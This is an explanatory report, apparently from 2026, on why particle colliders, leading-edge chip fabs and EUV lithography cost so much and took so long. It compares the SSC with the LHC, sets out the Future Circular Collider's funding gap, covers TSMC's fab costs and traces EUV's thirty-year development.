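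That is equivalent to about $6.7 billion in 1993 dollars, roughly three-fifths of the last SSC estimate, for about a third of the collision energy. The SSC would have cost less per TeV, even though CERN didn't have to dig a new tunnel. But Congress had to fund its higher total cost.

CERN's member states handled a large LHC overrun in 2001 very differently from the way Congress handled the SSC's. They govern the laboratory through a Council that generally works by consensus. No committee of politicians could summon the LHC project's leader, Lyndon Evans, to testify under oath, and he didn't have to fight for the project's survival every year. Before approving the LHC, the Council also made CERN consider the needs of other sciences. In the United States, physicists from other fields who feared losing money had no such forum, so they attacked the SSC in newspapers and congressional hearings.

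CERN also looked for foreign partners before it fully committed. *Tunnel Visions*, by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, describes how money and equipment from countries including Japan, India, Russia and the United States allowed Evans to build the full 14 TeV machine. Without that help, CERN might have had to start with a weaker machine and upgrade it later.

CERN paid for some of the rest with internal savings. It cut about 800 permanent jobs during construction, according to Canelli (2026), in *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics*. Florencia Canelli, a physicist who represents Swiss science on the CERN Council, thinks the LHC succeeded because its backers were willing to see it through, whereas Riordan gives more weight to its size and international funding. The job cuts support Canelli's view, but CERN was an established laboratory that could make them, while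 the new laboratory in Texas had very little to cut.

### The price of the next ring

The LHC is now closed for an upgrade that will let it produce many more collisions. It should restart in 2030 and run until 2041. CERN wants to follow it with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new 91 km tunnel under France and Switzerland. The first machine, FCC-ee, would collide electrons and positrons at 88 to 365 GeV. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy that makes FCC-ee its preferred next collider, but the Council has not yet approved construction.

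The machine would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs. This covers the tunnel, technical infrastructure, accelerators and four detectors, and would be spent over about 15 years, according to CERN Courier. The total was worth $17.4 billion in April 2025 and about $19 billion by June 2026, although the price in francs had not changed.

Shiltsev told Scientific American that the estimate broadly agreed with an earlier comparison of colliders he had worked on (*New Plan for Particle Physics Megaproject Leaves out Funding Details*). Independent experts found no technical obstacle that would rule the project out. After a meeting that November, CERN (2025) reported that the Council had still asked for more work to reduce the uncertainty in the cost.

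Slightly more than a third of the money, over 5 billion francs, would go to excavation. This limits what CERN can save by building a simpler machine. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) describes a reduced version with two collision points instead of four, 40% less power for accelerating the beams and no study of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. These cuts would save only about 15%.

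Cheaper design work would directly save even less. CERN's feasibility study, which had about 1,500 contributors, cost 113 million francs, less than 1% of the construction estimate. Even if AI did the whole study for free, the collider's price would hardly change unless AI also found a way to dig less tunnel or build cheaper equipment.

### Who might pay

Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said in 2025 that the existing budget could cover 65% of the construction cost. Private donors have also pledged about $1 billion, the first time they have backed one of CERN's main projects. They include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt (CERN, 2025).

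| | Full version (billions of francs) | Reduced version (billions of francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| CERN's existing budget | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Private pledges | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Still to find | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that CERN would put as much of its own money into the reduced version as into the full one, and both columns assume that the donors pay everything they have pledged. An overrun on the scale of the LHC's would cost more than the donors' pledges and the savings from the cuts combined.

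CERN's member states may not be able to fill the gap. Many are spending more on defence, and Germany, the largest contributor, has questioned whether the project is affordable, as WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October. Mark Thomson, who now leads CERN, is trying to persuade governments that their companies would benefit from the technology, such as superconductors that work at higher temperatures. The European Commission has included the FCC among 11 "Moonshot" projects in its draft budget for 2028–34, but this does not yet amount to a grant.

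China could be an important partner. Its physicists have designed a similar machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), but the government left it out of the national plan for 2026–30. Yifang Wang, who leads the CEPC project, told Physics Today that his colleagues would instead seek government support for joining the FCC. If CERN has not approved FCC-ee by 2029, they will again ask their government to fund the CEPC. Their interest helps CERN and puts some pressure on it to decide, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government to paying for the FCC.

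The decision is due around 2028, when CERN should have finished a more detailed reference design. A technical design would follow from 2029 to 2032, according to *FCC Week Summary* (2026), slides from a meeting at IHEP, the Beijing institute behind the CEPC. Construction would start in the early 2030s, and the first data would arrive around 2045 or a few years later.

CERN also has to deal with the people who live above the proposed tunnel. France held a public debate from 2 June to 1 October 2026 (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026, *Projet FCC du CERN*), and Switzerland ran a parallel consultation. More than 2,400 people attended the meetings, according to *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* (Terra, 2026). The French commission in charge of the debate set 3 December as the date for its assessment, and CERN must reply to it.

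Some opponents want more than a consultation. In September, 80 French and Swiss elected officials who were worried about the environmental impact demanded greater transparency (Terra, 2026, *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur*). A coalition in Geneva has since launched an initiative for public votes on the canton's position whenever CERN needs permission for major building work. These votes would only be advisory (La Télé, 2026, *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC*), so they could embarrass the project's backers but not stop the project.

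### Is the physics worth the price?

Physicists expected the SSC and the LHC to find either the Higgs boson or something else that played its role. FCC-ee has no comparable target and would instead measure the Higgs boson and other known particles much more precisely, in the hope that some results differ slightly from the predictions of the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles. Canelli points out that this theory does not account for dark matter or explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. More precise measurements could provide clues to these problems, but this is not guaranteed.

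Supporters think the range of possible measurements justifies the cost. Catherine Biscarat, a physicist in Toulouse, said in ScienceAlert's *Huge 56 mile particle smasher is possible says CERN report* that the field needs a machine as "rich in possibilities" as the FCC. Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) claim in *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* that the benefits of FCC-ee would exceed its costs even under the most cautious assumptions. However, the project's own planners produced that result, and it doesn't show that other research would be a worse use of the money.

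Some physicists would prefer a linear collider, which could do much of the Higgs research for less money. Roser and colleagues estimated that the 250 GeV International Linear Collider would cost $7–12 billion in 2021 dollars. Karl Jakobs, who coordinated the European strategy, considers the alternatives inferior because FCC-ee could study more kinds of physics and its tunnel could later house a much more powerful proton collider.

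That second machine, FCC-hh, would cost another 18.8 billion francs and start in 2072 at the earliest, when a student who begins a doctorate in 2026 at age 25 would be 71. John Womersley, a former British delegate to the CERN Council, compared the combined plan to "a 70-year mortgage" and said almost nobody he had spoken to liked it. The Council's unanimous vote a year later suggests the plan has more support than he found, although it is much easier for a government to vote for a strategy than to pay for a collider.

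CERN now plans for FCC-hh to reach 85 TeV, down from the 100 TeV it first proposed. That would take magnets of about 14 tesla in a 91 km tunnel. Gianotti called this a conservative assumption based on magnets available today, and said that better superconducting materials might raise the energy to 120 TeV. noe21 (2026), a Geneva environmental group that opposes the project, says the proton collider still needs 20 to 30 years of research. It objects that CERN would dig a tunnel sized for FCC-hh before knowing whether it could build the machine, and would waste part of the money if it never did.

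CERN reused LEP's tunnel for the LHC in the same way, and the saving helped make the LHC affordable. But the LHC started 19 years after LEP, while FCC-hh would start at least 27 years after FCC-ee on the current schedule. FCC-hh would also use magnets more than one and a half times as strong as the LHC's.

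## Why does a leading-edge chip factory cost tens of billions of dollars?

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is over three times the full price of CERN's next collider, the Future Circular Collider. Chipmakers pay for their fabs mainly by selling chips, while CERN has to persuade governments and donors to pay for the collider.

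TSMC spends about 70–80% of its budget on its most advanced nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" once referred to the size of features on the chip, but they are now only labels. TSMC began mass production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025.

### Rock's law and actual prices

Nobody seems sure when Rock's law, the rule that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, first appeared. The economics blog Conversable Economist dates it to about 1965, when Gordon Moore made his forecast about transistor counts. That looks too early, because Arthur Rock made the observation as an Intel board member, and Intel was founded in 1968.

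*The price of independence*, an article from the British engineering institution IET, reports that Rock observed in the late 1990s that the cost of equipping a fab had risen from $12,000 to $12 million in about thirty years. These are probably prices for single machines, because they are far too low for whole fabs, which were costing Intel over $2.5 billion each in 1997. If so, machine prices doubled about every three years, faster than Rock's law. A modern lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers, costs about $200 million, so the doubling time since the late 1990s has been closer to seven years.

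The most expensive new fabs cost about $14 billion in 2015, after doubling in price every seven or eight years since 1997. Rock's law would have put the 2015 price at $59 billion. The analyst firm International Business Strategies estimates that a 2 nm fab costs $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. If that is right, the next doubling took about a decade.

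TSMC's announced plans work out cheaper per plant, and even the Arizona average of $25 billion is probably an upper limit. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that the $100 billion for Arizona would pay for "four or more" plants, and that this number included packaging plants, which assemble finished chips into usable parts.

The largest figure comes from Terafab, a Texas project by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, with Intel as a partner. Its $55 billion price is a poor guide to the cost of one fab because it covers several phases of a giant site, and the full project would cost $119 billion. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, nevertheless offers the $55 billion figure as a more realistic estimate of what a new fab costs.

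### Are the factories just bigger?

A fab that costs twice as much but makes twice as many chips is no more expensive per chip. IBS's estimates allow a fair comparison because both fabs have the same output.

| IBS estimate | 3 nm | 2 nm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fab | $20 billion | $28 billion | 40% |
| Wafers started per month | 50,000 | 50,000 | None |
| Capital cost per wafer of monthly capacity | $400,000 | $560,000 | 40% |
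| Price a customer pays per wafer | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% |

TSMC has confirmed this increase but not its size. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs "substantially" more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. He said it would cost even more at A14, the 1.4 nm node that TSMC plans to mass-produce from 2028. Huang was explaining why TSMC needs high profits, so he had a reason to emphasise the cost, but his account agrees with IBS's.

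Larger output explains more of the cost increase over longer periods. Around 2002, chipmakers moved from 200 mm wafers to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. IBS's $28 billion is nearly 11 times what Intel paid. If a modern fab handles as many wafers as the Intel fab did in 1997, the cost per unit of silicon area rose only about fivefold. Adjusting for general inflation roughly halves that, leaving a real increase of a little over twofold. If modern fabs handle more wafers, the real increase per unit of area is smaller still.

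### What the money buys

The two main capital costs are the machines and the building that holds them. The building needs a cleanroom for making the chips, with filters that remove dust from the air because a speck can ruin a circuit. It also has to supply very pure water and gases, remove waste and keep the machines from vibrating.

A chip consists of many layers, and workers rarely touch the wafer while machines build them up:

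1. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film.
2. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a kind of stencil, to print a pattern on the film.
3. Chemicals wash away part of the film, leaving gaps in the shape of the pattern.
4. Other machines etch the material under the gaps or deposit new material.
5. A polishing machine flattens the surface for the next layer.

In 2023 the consultancy BCG found that each major new node had typically needed 5–15% more mask layers than the one before. To produce the same number of wafers, a fab therefore needs more machines, a larger cleanroom and more supporting equipment. It also uses more water, electricity and gas. BCG expected staff numbers to stay fairly stable because leading fabs are already highly automated.

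Based on IET's figures, each extra layer requires roughly $115 million of lithography equipment at a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. A lithography machine takes about 30 seconds to print one layer on one wafer, so it could print about 86,000 in a month if it never stopped, and the fab needs more than half of a machine for each extra layer. Patel and Koch (2024) estimate in *Clash of the Foundries* that all the tools for one critical layer can cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at the largest fabs.

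Tom's Hardware attributes the $8 billion difference in cost between 3 nm and 2 nm fabs to extra extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but these can't account for all of it. $8 billion would buy 40 machines at $200 million each. Even if they ran only half the time, those machines could print about 35 extra layers on every wafer. A leading chip has roughly 100 mask layers, so BCG's range implies only 5 to 15 more. Much of the increase must come from other machines, higher prices and the building.

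BCG estimated that a leading-edge chip factory finished in 2026 would cost $35–43 billion to build and run for ten years, a third to two-thirds more than one at 2023 prices. One main reason it gave was that chipmakers would adopt "high-NA" EUV machines, which print finer details. According to LaPedus, these cost $400 million each, versus $180 million for a standard EUV machine. They also print only half the area per exposure, so a large AI chip needs two exposures that line up exactly.

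TSMC has avoided the expense of high-NA machines by finding ways to print smaller features with standard ones. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October results that the company now plans to adopt high-NA machines in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough. This part of a factory's cost depends on technique, since TSMC's engineers have postponed it for several years.

Location also affects the cost. BCG found that American construction prices had risen by 6% a year since 2021, and that chipmakers can save one or two years by expanding an existing plant. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 later.

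### Why smaller features need more steps

Wiring causes much of the difficulty. A chip's transistors are tiny switches, and layers of metal above them carry power and signals. More transistors need more wires, which must be thinner to fit. Patel and Koch report that power passes through at least 15 metal layers to reach the transistors in a 3 nm chip. Chipmakers use most of their EUV lithography on wires and connections, not on the transistors.

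Thin wires also waste power. The resistance of copper rises steeply once a wire is less than about 100 nm wide, and the narrowest wires are now well under 20 nm wide. This is a physical constraint on copper, but engineers can change the layout or look for another metal.

Intel, Samsung and TSMC have each chosen to move the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Machines build the transistors and front wiring, then turn the wafer over, bond it to a support, grind it thin and build the power wires on the exposed side. Patel and Koch estimate that this cuts the power use of fast chips by about 15–20%, but it increases the total number of layers by up to 20%.

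The back layers must also line up with the existing transistors, even though bonding slightly distorts the wafer. In Intel's version, an error of 10 nm is acceptable. TSMC's version connects the wires directly to the underside of the transistors, which saves more space but requires an accuracy of better than 5 nm, and therefore more expensive lithography.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

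A more expensive wafer can still produce cheaper transistors if enough of them fit on it. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, expresses the relationship as:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

"Good" silicon is the part of the wafer that yields working chips. Each new node traditionally made features 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the cost of processing a given area stayed constant, the cost of a transistor also halved, which is a fall of 21% a year with a new node every three years. The fall became almost 30% a year when the industry moved to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s.

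The cost of processing each unit of wafer area stayed almost constant for decades because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers. The industry expected to move to 450 mm wafers around 2012 but never did. Transistors also began to shrink more slowly. At Intel, the area per transistor fell by an average of 38% per node between the 130 nm and 22 nm generations, partly because the wiring had become more complicated. At that rate, a transistor gets cheaper only if the cost of processing each unit of area rises by less than about 60% per node.

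Economists and chipmakers disagree about how much the trend has weakened. Flamm found that price declines had slowed for memory chips, chips from contract manufacturers and Intel's processors. The evidence against a slowdown comes mainly from Intel. In 2015 Intel showed shareholders an index of its cost per transistor without dollar amounts, so outsiders could not check it against actual costs.

More recent estimates suggest that some transistors have stopped getting cheaper. TSMC claims that SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, is 22% denser in its 2 nm process than in its improved 3 nm process. If IBS is right that the price of a wafer rises by 50%, each unit of that memory will cost about 23% more. Tom's Hardware also mentions a lower estimate of $25,000 per wafer, which would make the memory about 2% more expensive. TSMC expects its A14 process to be nearly 20% denser than 2 nm,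 so the cost per transistor will fall only if wafer costs rise by less than that.

Wafer prices include TSMC's profit as well as its costs. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so its average wafer sold for about three times what it cost to make. If IBS's two fabs ran at full capacity for five years, their capital cost would be about $6,700 per wafer at 3 nm and $9,300 at 2 nm. That $2,600 difference is only about a quarter of the $10,000 increase in price. Other manufacturing costs and TSMC's profit would have to account for the rest.

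Customers also care about how much power a chip uses. TSMC says A14 chips will use 25–30% less power than 2 nm chips at the same speed. A company with a large electricity bill might reasonably buy them even if each transistor costs more.

### Who still builds leading-edge fabs

Far fewer companies build leading-edge fabs than in 1997, when Moore gave his interview. LaPedus lists only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as introducing 2 nm processes. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over IBM's chip plants, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. IBM still develops manufacturing technology but relies on Samsung to make its server chips.

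Many companies stopped making their own chips because a fab is affordable only if it stays busy. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips and pay other companies, called foundries, to make them. As Conversable Economist explains, a foundry can combine orders from customers whose busy periods differ and spread its research costs among them.

A newcomer would struggle to match TSMC's scale. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government support, plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027 using technology from IBM. Patel and Koch note that Rapidus plans to start 25,000 wafers a month, while TSMC typically reaches more than 100,000 in the first few years of a node. They also warned in 2024 that rising costs could force Samsung or Intel to drop out, but both are still competing.

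Money alone would not let a newcomer catch up quickly. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production, and that "there are no shortcuts." Some of this work has to be done in sequence, because TSMC must make test chips and learn from them before it can produce millions.

TSMC spent $167 billion on plants and equipment in the five years to 2025, but only $30 billion on research and development. If the research and development had cost nothing, TSMC would have directly saved about 15% of the combined total.

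### AI customers and the bill

TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and the 2026 budget is about 50% higher. Most of this growth is a response to demand, so it doesn't mean each fab has become twice as expensive. When an analyst asked what was driving the latest increase, Wei said, "It's all AI related, everything." He later said TSMC was also paying more for its tools.

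High-performance computing provided 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share from smartphones fell from 29% to 22%. High-performance computing includes other processors as well as AI chips, so its share overstates AI's. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, made up somewhat under a fifth of revenue in 2025.

TSMC's sales have grown fast enough to cover its capital spending. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts that spending at around 30% of revenue over the past three years. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% and left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That implies capital spending of about 35% of revenue for the year. Analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

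TSMC has to commit this money years before it knows how many chips it will sell. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive about growth. TSMC therefore estimates demand itself and checks how quickly its customers are building the data centres that will use the chips.

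## Why did EUV lithography take more than thirty years?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. The first phone with an EUV-printed chip went on sale in 2019. In between, engineers had to find better ideas, but they also had to build machines, run them until parts wore out and raise the money to continue.

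### Why chipmakers wanted a shorter wavelength

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure is:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the mask design and the quality of the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Chipmakers typically achieve a k1 of 0.3 to 0.4, according to *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, a set of ASML slides (Fomenkov, 2019). It was once above 0.75, and the theoretical limit is 0.25, so chipmakers have little room left to lower it.

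EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k1 at 0.32 and a numerical aperture of 0.33, the smallest printable feature is 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 13 nm. ASML's newer machines have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature to about 8 nm. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35. With the same k1, their smallest feature is about 46 nm.

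Chipmakers can get finer patterns from the older machines by splitting each pattern across several exposures, but this is slow and adds chances for error. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that ASML estimates a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV.

### How the machine works

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, through a vacuum vessel at a rate of 50,000 per second.
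2. A first laser pulse, the pre-pulse, spreads each droplet into a thin target about 400 micrometres wide, to match the main laser beam.
3. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, turns the tin into a plasma about 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light.
4. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the part of the machine that does the printing.
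5. More mirrors send the light to the mask, which is itself a mirror with the circuit pattern on it, and then shrink the reflected image onto the wafer.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror consists of many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after eleven reflections.

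Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues calculated in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that a machine needs a little over half a watt of EUV light at the wafer to print 100 wafers an hour. Because of losses in the mirrors and elsewhere, the source must produce more than 200 W, which takes more than 20 kW of laser light. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* puts the electricity supply for the whole system at 1 MW, so about one two-millionth of the power reaches the wafer as EUV light.

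The vacuum, masks and resists caused problems too. Many ordinary materials give off gas in a vacuum, so ASML had to change what it built with and how it cleaned the parts. A speck of dust on a mask can spoil every chip the mask prints. A protective film keeps dust off the mask but absorbs some of the light. The film available in 2018 let 83% through. Because the light crosses the film on the way to the mask and on the way back, the film would absorb nearly a third of it.

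Resist makers have to balance fine detail, smooth edges and sensitivity to light. Fomenkov reports that an index combining all three, in which lower is better, fell from 4.0 in 2013 to 1.9 in 2019.

### From the first images to volume production

Kinoshita presented his results in 1986 to an audience he described as highly sceptical. His features were 4 micrometres wide, and he made the light with a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off radiation. AT&T's researchers also used a synchrotron to print 50 nm features in 1990, according to Naulleau (2019) in *EUV Lithography*. Reviewers had rejected the company's earlier proposal to the US government, partly because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

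The United States took the lead in the 1990s. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, and three national laboratories began a joint programme with AT&T in 1994. When the Department of Energy stopped funding it, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories. ASML started its own programme that year and joined the consortium in 1999.

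| Who set the target | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EUV LLC, late 1990s | A machine ready for fabs in 2004 | ASML shipped two research prototypes in 2006 |
| Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme | Volume production in 2006 | Volume production began around 2019 |
| ASML, Nikon and Canon, mid-2000s | Production-ready machines by 2009 | ASML shipped its first production system in 2013 |

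The 2006 prototype took more than 21 hours to print one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. A year earlier, a conference speaker had predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left only ASML.

Chipmakers had intended to start using EUV around 2010. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, writes that the light source's lack of power was by far the main reason they did not.

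| Year | EUV power | Laser energy converted to EUV | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 30 W | Not given | Unstable |
| 2011 | 10 W | 0.8% | Steady, at customers' sites |
| 2013 | 50 W | 2.5% | Development machines |
| 2014 | Over 40 W, later 100 W | Not given | First production machines |
| 2015–16 | 210 W | Over 5% | One-hour run on a modified machine |
| 2017–18 | 250 W | 6% | Machines shipped to customers |
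| 2025 | 1,000 W | Not given | Demonstration |

The 2007 figure comes from Laser Focus World, the 2025 figure from ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the rest from Fomenkov and colleagues and from Fomenkov's slides. The 2011 figure is lower than the 2007 figure because it counts only light steady enough to print with. At 250 W a machine could print about 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers began to invest heavily in 2018.

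### What it cost

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. That is roughly a quarter of the estimated price of one 2 nm fab. DARPA, the US military's research agency, put about $1 billion into advanced lithography in general between 1991 and 2005. EUV machines became much more expensive than their makers had expected. In 2001 ASML and Nikon quoted $15–20 million per machine, but the first pre-production system in 2010 cost $120 million.

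In 2012 ASML's three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to invest over €5 billion in the company, but only a small part of it paid for EUV research. The customers bought €3.85 billion of new shares and promised €1.38 billion for research over five years (ASML, November 2012). ASML had planned from the start to give the proceeds of the share sale to its other shareholders, under terms it announced in July.

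Intel (2012) allocated €276 million of its research money to EUV and €553 million to 450 mm wafers, which the industry never adopted. If all of TSMC's and Samsung's research money went to EUV, as the July terms imply, the three customers contributed about €830 million to it. Intel hoped the whole deal would bring the new equipment forward by as much as two years.

### Delays that a better idea would have shortened

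The light source became 25 times as powerful between 2011 and 2017, mostly because more of the laser's energy was converted to EUV light. The share converted rose 7.5-fold, while the laser power reaching the tin droplets rose only 2.7-fold, from 8 kW to 21.5 kW. The pre-pulse was central to this improvement because it spreads each small, dense droplet, which would absorb the main pulse poorly, into a wide, thin target that lets more of the tin give off light.

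Researchers also misjudged which approach would work. In 1997 a task force of the American industry group SEMATECH ranked EUV fourth, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. Nikon kept working on electron beams until 2005, when it concluded that they would never print wafers fast enough. EUV LLC's researchers at first ranked laser-heated tin plasma last among six candidate light sources, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*.

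In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*, Hans Meiling of ASML said the eventual design combined knowledge from several fields, including steel-cutting lasers, electrical discharges and military laser research. An AI that knew all these fields might have suggested the combination earlier.

But a good idea could still take years to reach a product. In 2008, Fujioka and colleagues published a paper on hitting tin droplets with two laser pulses, a pre-pulse and a main pulse (cited in *Controlling ion kinetic energy distributions in laser produced plasma sources*, 2018). ASML's first production machines with a pre-pulse were not running until mid-2014. Its engineers had to hit 50,000 moving droplets a second, each of them twice, and build a laser that could deliver well-shaped pulses at high power.

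### Delays from building, running and wearing out hardware

The collector mirror sits close to the exploding tin, which gradually coats and damages it. ASML fills the vessel with low-pressure hydrogen to slow the flying tin and turn deposits into a gas that pumps can remove. To find out whether a change protects the mirror, engineers have to run the source and watch the mirror wear.

The mirror in the first production model lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, it would lose a tenth of its reflectivity in about four days of continuous firing. By 2019 ASML had cut the loss to 0.15% per billion pulses, so the same wear took about 15 days. Each improvement therefore made the next test longer, adding to the serial time.

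Early on, developers wanted the most important parts of the source to last 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. The collector mirror still fell far short of that in 2019, so ASML also made it quicker to replace. Replacing it stopped the first production model for 120 hours. By 2019 that was down to 28 hours, and ASML designed its next model to cut it to under eight.

Chipmakers also needed practice. They had to adjust masks, resists and design software to the new machines, and a change to one often affected the others. In *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022), Benschop said that chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn to use the technology fully. By 2019 chipmakers had printed about 4.5 million EUV wafers, more than half of them since the start of 2018.

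### Delays from funding, politics and weak demand

When the Department of Energy withdrew, the American research team might have broken up if Intel had not stepped in. After the dot-com crash of 2001, worldwide chip sales fell 32%, and most companies had less to spend on research. DARPA ended its lithography programme in 2005, when EUV still had serious technical problems.

The US government also kept Japanese equipment makers out of EUV LLC. The consortium's former head later said this prevented strong competition to supply EUV machines. It is hard to know how much time competition would have saved, since Nikon and Canon both had their own programmes, which failed.

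Part of the delay did little harm, because chipmakers kept finding ways to make smaller features with deep ultraviolet light. VerWey says this made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s.

Suppliers became a bigger constraint once the machines worked. ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of each machine itself and buys the rest. When it tried to raise production from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, its main difficulty was getting enough parts.

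### How much time could faster thinking have saved?

Chipmakers had wanted EUV around 2010, so a perfect programme would have given them the machines about nine years earlier, not thirty. (An industry roadmap from the mid-1990s had called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, but the older machines turned out to have more life in them.)

If better ideas had given ASML a working 250 W source in the laboratory by 2010, a product might have followed by about 2012, since Fomenkov says a power level typically takes about two years to go from research demonstration to product. If chipmakers had then needed one or two nodes of practice, at about two years each, volume production would have started between 2014 and 2016, three to five years earlier than it did.

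This estimate is rough. It could be too low, because chipmakers practiced partly on weak early machines while ASML was still improving the source. It could be too high, because ASML learned much of what it knew about droplets, debris and mirrors by running those machines. Simulation could have replaced some of the experiments on them. ASML models the plasma in up to three dimensions, but its engineers still check the results against measurements, and the fastest models are the least accurate.

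A better estimate would require knowing how long engineers spent working out solutions and how long they spent waiting for parts or test results. The published history doesn't separate the two. VerWey found comparatively few papers on the light source, even though it was the hardest problem, and suggests that companies kept the work secret.

### High-aperture machines

ASML's "high-NA" machines, which have an aperture of 0.55, cost more than twice as much as standard ones. The wider aperture also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp by nearly two-thirds, other things being equal, because this depth falls with the square of the aperture.

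The new optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, whereas the standard optics shrink it fourfold in both, so each exposure covers only half the usual area. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with masks twice as long. ASML (2026) expects a pilot line for them by 2031 and a system ready for production by 2033. The longer masks could raise the machines' output by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

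These machines are also arriving later than planned. Fomenkov said in his 2019 slides that chipmakers would need them for 3 nm chips, but TSMC has since produced 3 nm and 2 nm chips without them. In 2022 ASML expected high-volume use in 2025, but no company sold a high-volume processor made partly with the new machines until Intel did in July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can print the same layers equally well on standard machines, so its product shows that the new machines work but not that chipmakers need them yet.

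Intel has processed more than a million wafers on high-aperture machines, about three-quarters of the world total, according to Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026). Samsung plans to use the machines for memory chips by 2028 (Business Wire's *Samsung Electronics and ASML expand strategic collaboration*). TSMC still called them too expensive in the spring of 2026, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months*, and only in September announced its plan to start using them in 2030. It expects to print more layers with them as transistors become more complicated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

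### Other sources of light

A laser with a shorter wavelength might make the tin source more efficient. Carbon dioxide lasers have a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, but simulations in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) suggest that tin converts the most energy at 2–4 micrometres. ASML would then need a laser in that range that was powerful and reliable enough to run in a fab.

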